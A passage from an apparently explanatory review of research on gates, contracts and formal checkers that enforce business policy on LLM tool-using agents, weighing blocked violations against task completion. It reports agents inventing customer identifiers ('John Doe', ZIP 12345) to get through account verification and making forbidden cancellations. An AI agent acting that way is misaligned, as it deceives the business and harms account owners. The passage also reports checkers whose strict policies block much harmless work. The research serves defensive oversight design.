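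The rule that let the last proposal through explains little of the result, because only 28 episodes reached three rejections in a row and only one of those succeeded. GPT-OSS-20B completed about 72 retail tasks with a violation while the judge was checking it, so the judge must have approved the offending calls in nearly all of them. Most of this model's retail violations involved invented customer or order identifiers, which look ordinary unless the judge traces where they came from.

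The experiment is therefore good evidence against using a weak model to check itself. It is poor evidence about the strict proof rule because the checker proved nothing, and an agent under that rule could never act after three refusals.

### Gates that raise task completion

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, replaced the judge with four short pieces of code called gates. They worked on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message. One gate blocked cancellations that broke the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flight status. The others checked baggage changes, passenger numbers, and whether the agent had read a record before altering it.

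The gates raised GPT-4o mini's task completion rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. But Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once, and given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

Blocking helped here but not in Sah and colleagues' tests because it stopped violations that change the final database, which both benchmarks compare with the correct one. An agent that invents an identifier or skips a confirmation can still produce the right entries, so stopping it doesn't raise the score. A forbidden cancellation makes the database wrong, and if it is blocked, the agent can still complete the task. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), τ²-bench includes tasks that an agent can complete only by refusing the customer's request.

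In one such task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The versions with gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without succeeded at most once in 16. The cancellation gate uses the booking record rather than the customer's claims.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution, counting a block as wrong if the reference solution makes that very change. Whether a gate is worth having depends on the share q of its blocks that are right, and on the chance ρ that the agent still completes the task after a block. Suppose a completed task is worth G, a violation does harm L, and any harmless call would have led to a completed task. Letting the blocked calls through would yield (1 − q)G − qL on average, and blocking them yields ρG, so blocking is worthwhile when

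q × L > (1 − q − ρ) × G

The last column below gives the break-even harm if the agent never recovers. The main tests did not include the fifth candidate, the basic economy gate.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Right to block | Harm above which blocking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | Any |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 0.29 G |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 20 G |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 0.20 G |
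| Passenger numbers | 9 | 9 | Any |

If the agent recovers half the time, the baggage gate's threshold falls to 9.5 G, still far more than a mispriced suitcase is likely to cost. The cancellation gate produced most of the gain in completed tasks. Removing any other gate from the set of five slightly raised completion, even the passenger gate, which never blocked a call wrongly. A correct block doesn't help an agent finish a task if the agent has no other way to complete it. On one task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly met the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

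Gates add little where the tools already enforce the rules. On eight retail tasks whose tools reject forbidden changes, completion fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues trace most of the drop to a programming error that blocked corrected requests. Their gates also let a call through if the gate crashes, which the strict proof rule would not allow.

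### Contracts that catch ordinary mistakes

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a formal contract with a precondition and a postcondition. The system keeps a list of verified facts and offers the model only tools whose preconditions those facts satisfy. After a tool runs, the system adds the result to the list only if it meets the postcondition. Otherwise, it discards the result and tries another tool.

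On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to live services such as maps and code repositories, the contracts rejected 29.4% of calls. Preconditions accounted for 17.6 percentage points of this and postconditions for 11.8. The most common reasons were invented values, empty results and badly formatted requests. The table shows the average success rate across three types of MCP-Universe tasks.

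| Checks in use | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 37.6% |
| Preconditions only | 30.9% | 46.2% |
| Postconditions only | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Both | 38.0% | 57.0% |

Most of these rejections don't set the agent back, because a call with an invented file name would have failed anyway. An empty search result is more dangerous because the service reports success and an unchecked agent builds on it. Catching such errors early leaves the agent more steps for its task, so here the requirement helps it achieve more, even though it prevents no harm to other people.

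Postconditions raise completion more than preconditions do, but they protect less because the system can only check a result after the tool has run. If a transfer's postcondition fails, the system can refuse to record the transfer as complete, but the money has already been sent. For irreversible actions, only the precondition acts as a proof requirement.

### What the agent can do after a refusal

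Sankar and colleagues tested their Lean checker on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The agents made at least 33 changes that the formal policy forbids when they ran without the checker, and none with it. Average task completion fell from 72.7% without the checker to 68.9% when the refusal message included only the fact that the call had not run. When the message also included the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange, completion was 70.9%, and the difference from unchecked agents was no longer statistically significant.

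With the hints, agents corrected 48 blocked actions instead of 34, and four of the five models completed more tasks than they did with bare refusals. The largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports a similar benefit from explanations. In 70 cases chosen because they triggered refusals, agents that received a full explanation still completed the user's task half the time, and no attack succeeded.

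A checker can sometimes find the correction itself. In Sankar and colleagues' example, an account has spent 60 of its 100 budget units and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. If the task permits a smaller amount, the checker can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it. This search repaired 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, typically in two milliseconds. The researchers have not yet connected it to a running agent.

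Hints can't help an agent finish a task if the policy forbids the actions the task requires. In a second benchmark, DTap, the same researchers gave agents permission to read records but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The checker worked correctly, but the policy it enforced allowed the agents to do very little.

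SOTERIA, a system by He and colleagues, has the model write its plan as a small program before it acts. An automatic prover then checks that every path through the plan obeys the policy and that none gets stuck. Suppose a plan cancels any reservation made within the past 24 hours, but the policy also requires the agent to check that no flight has departed. The prover finds the missing step, and the model repairs the plan before calling any tool. A monitor still checks each call, and when it blocks one, the agent can see from the plan which steps remain.

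Across 207 tasks and four models, agents using SOTERIA broke none of the formal rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternative. Part of this gain probably comes from simply having a good plan, because SOTERIA also supplies a library of ready-made procedures. A plan that the prover cannot fully verify may still go ahead, with the monitor as the only guarantee.

Refusals can also cause more refusals. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (2026) describes a checker that blocks a call, records the resulting error, and then treats that error as a reason to block the next attempt. Relaxing the checker when this happened restored task completion in some tests. Under a strict proof rule, designers can't relax the safety condition in this way, but they can stop counting the checker's own refusals as evidence against the agent.

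### Turning a policy into formal rules

Gates and contracts need rules that a computer can evaluate, but companies write their policies in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls translating policies into such rules the bottleneck of the whole approach. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and 96.1% of its translations were well formed but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These models are old, and current ones probably do better. The survey gives these figures its lowest rating for certainty, as it does the findings of Sah and colleagues.

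Even a model that is good at translating policies into rules makes mistakes over a whole policy. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for three businesses. If each rule independently had a 95% chance of being right, all 45 would be right only about 10% of the time, and at 99% per rule, only 64% of the time. Sankar and colleagues therefore had people review and correct the rules that a model had drafted, as did He and colleagues.

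Errors in translating written rules into formal ones are hard to spot because the wrong rule often looks like the right one. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) translates each formal rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence. In one test this caught 26 of 31 errors. The five it missed dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. *MANTRA* (2026) instead compares two formal versions of a policy, using a solver to search for a sequence of calls that one accepts and the other rejects. This finds any disagreement up to the sequence length searched, but it can't detect a misreading that both versions share.

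Other wrong rules require too much and block useful calls. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks about the weather in New York, and the first tool correctly returns 72 degrees and sunshine. The contract also requires a humidity reading, so the system discards the answer and calls a second tool. The rule only adds one extra call here, but without a second tool the user would get no answer.

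### A call that obeys the rule and defeats its purpose

A rule can also match the written policy word for word and still fail to serve the policy's purpose. In one of Sah and colleagues' retail episodes without a checker, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent invented some and looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, which the simulated shop accepted.

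Suppose the shop has this formal rule:

for every change to account u, an earlier lookup by name and ZIP code must have returned u

The agent's lookup returned an account, so a change to that account satisfies the rule, and a sound checker will prove this and allow the call. The rule was meant to establish that the person in the conversation owns the account, but the formula doesn't mention that person.

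The shop could add a condition that the name and ZIP code must appear in the customer's own messages. Sah and colleagues propose a similar rule, which would reject any identifier that the agent had not obtained earlier in the session. The shop's condition would block the invented John Doe, but a stranger who types in a neighbour's name and ZIP code would still pass with a valid proof.

A third version of the rule could require a code sent to the phone number on the account. Suppose that, of 1,000 people asking for an address change, 10 are strangers who know the owner's details and 50 are real customers who can't receive the code. With the values from the opening example, +10 for a proper change and −200 for a harmful one, the second version scores 990 × 10 − 10 × 200 = 7,900. The third scores 940 × 10 = 9,400, if no stranger can obtain a code. The third version does better even though it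 turns away 50 real customers to stop 10 strangers. It would do worse if more than 200 real customers couldn't receive the code, unless the shop sent them to staff instead of refusing them.
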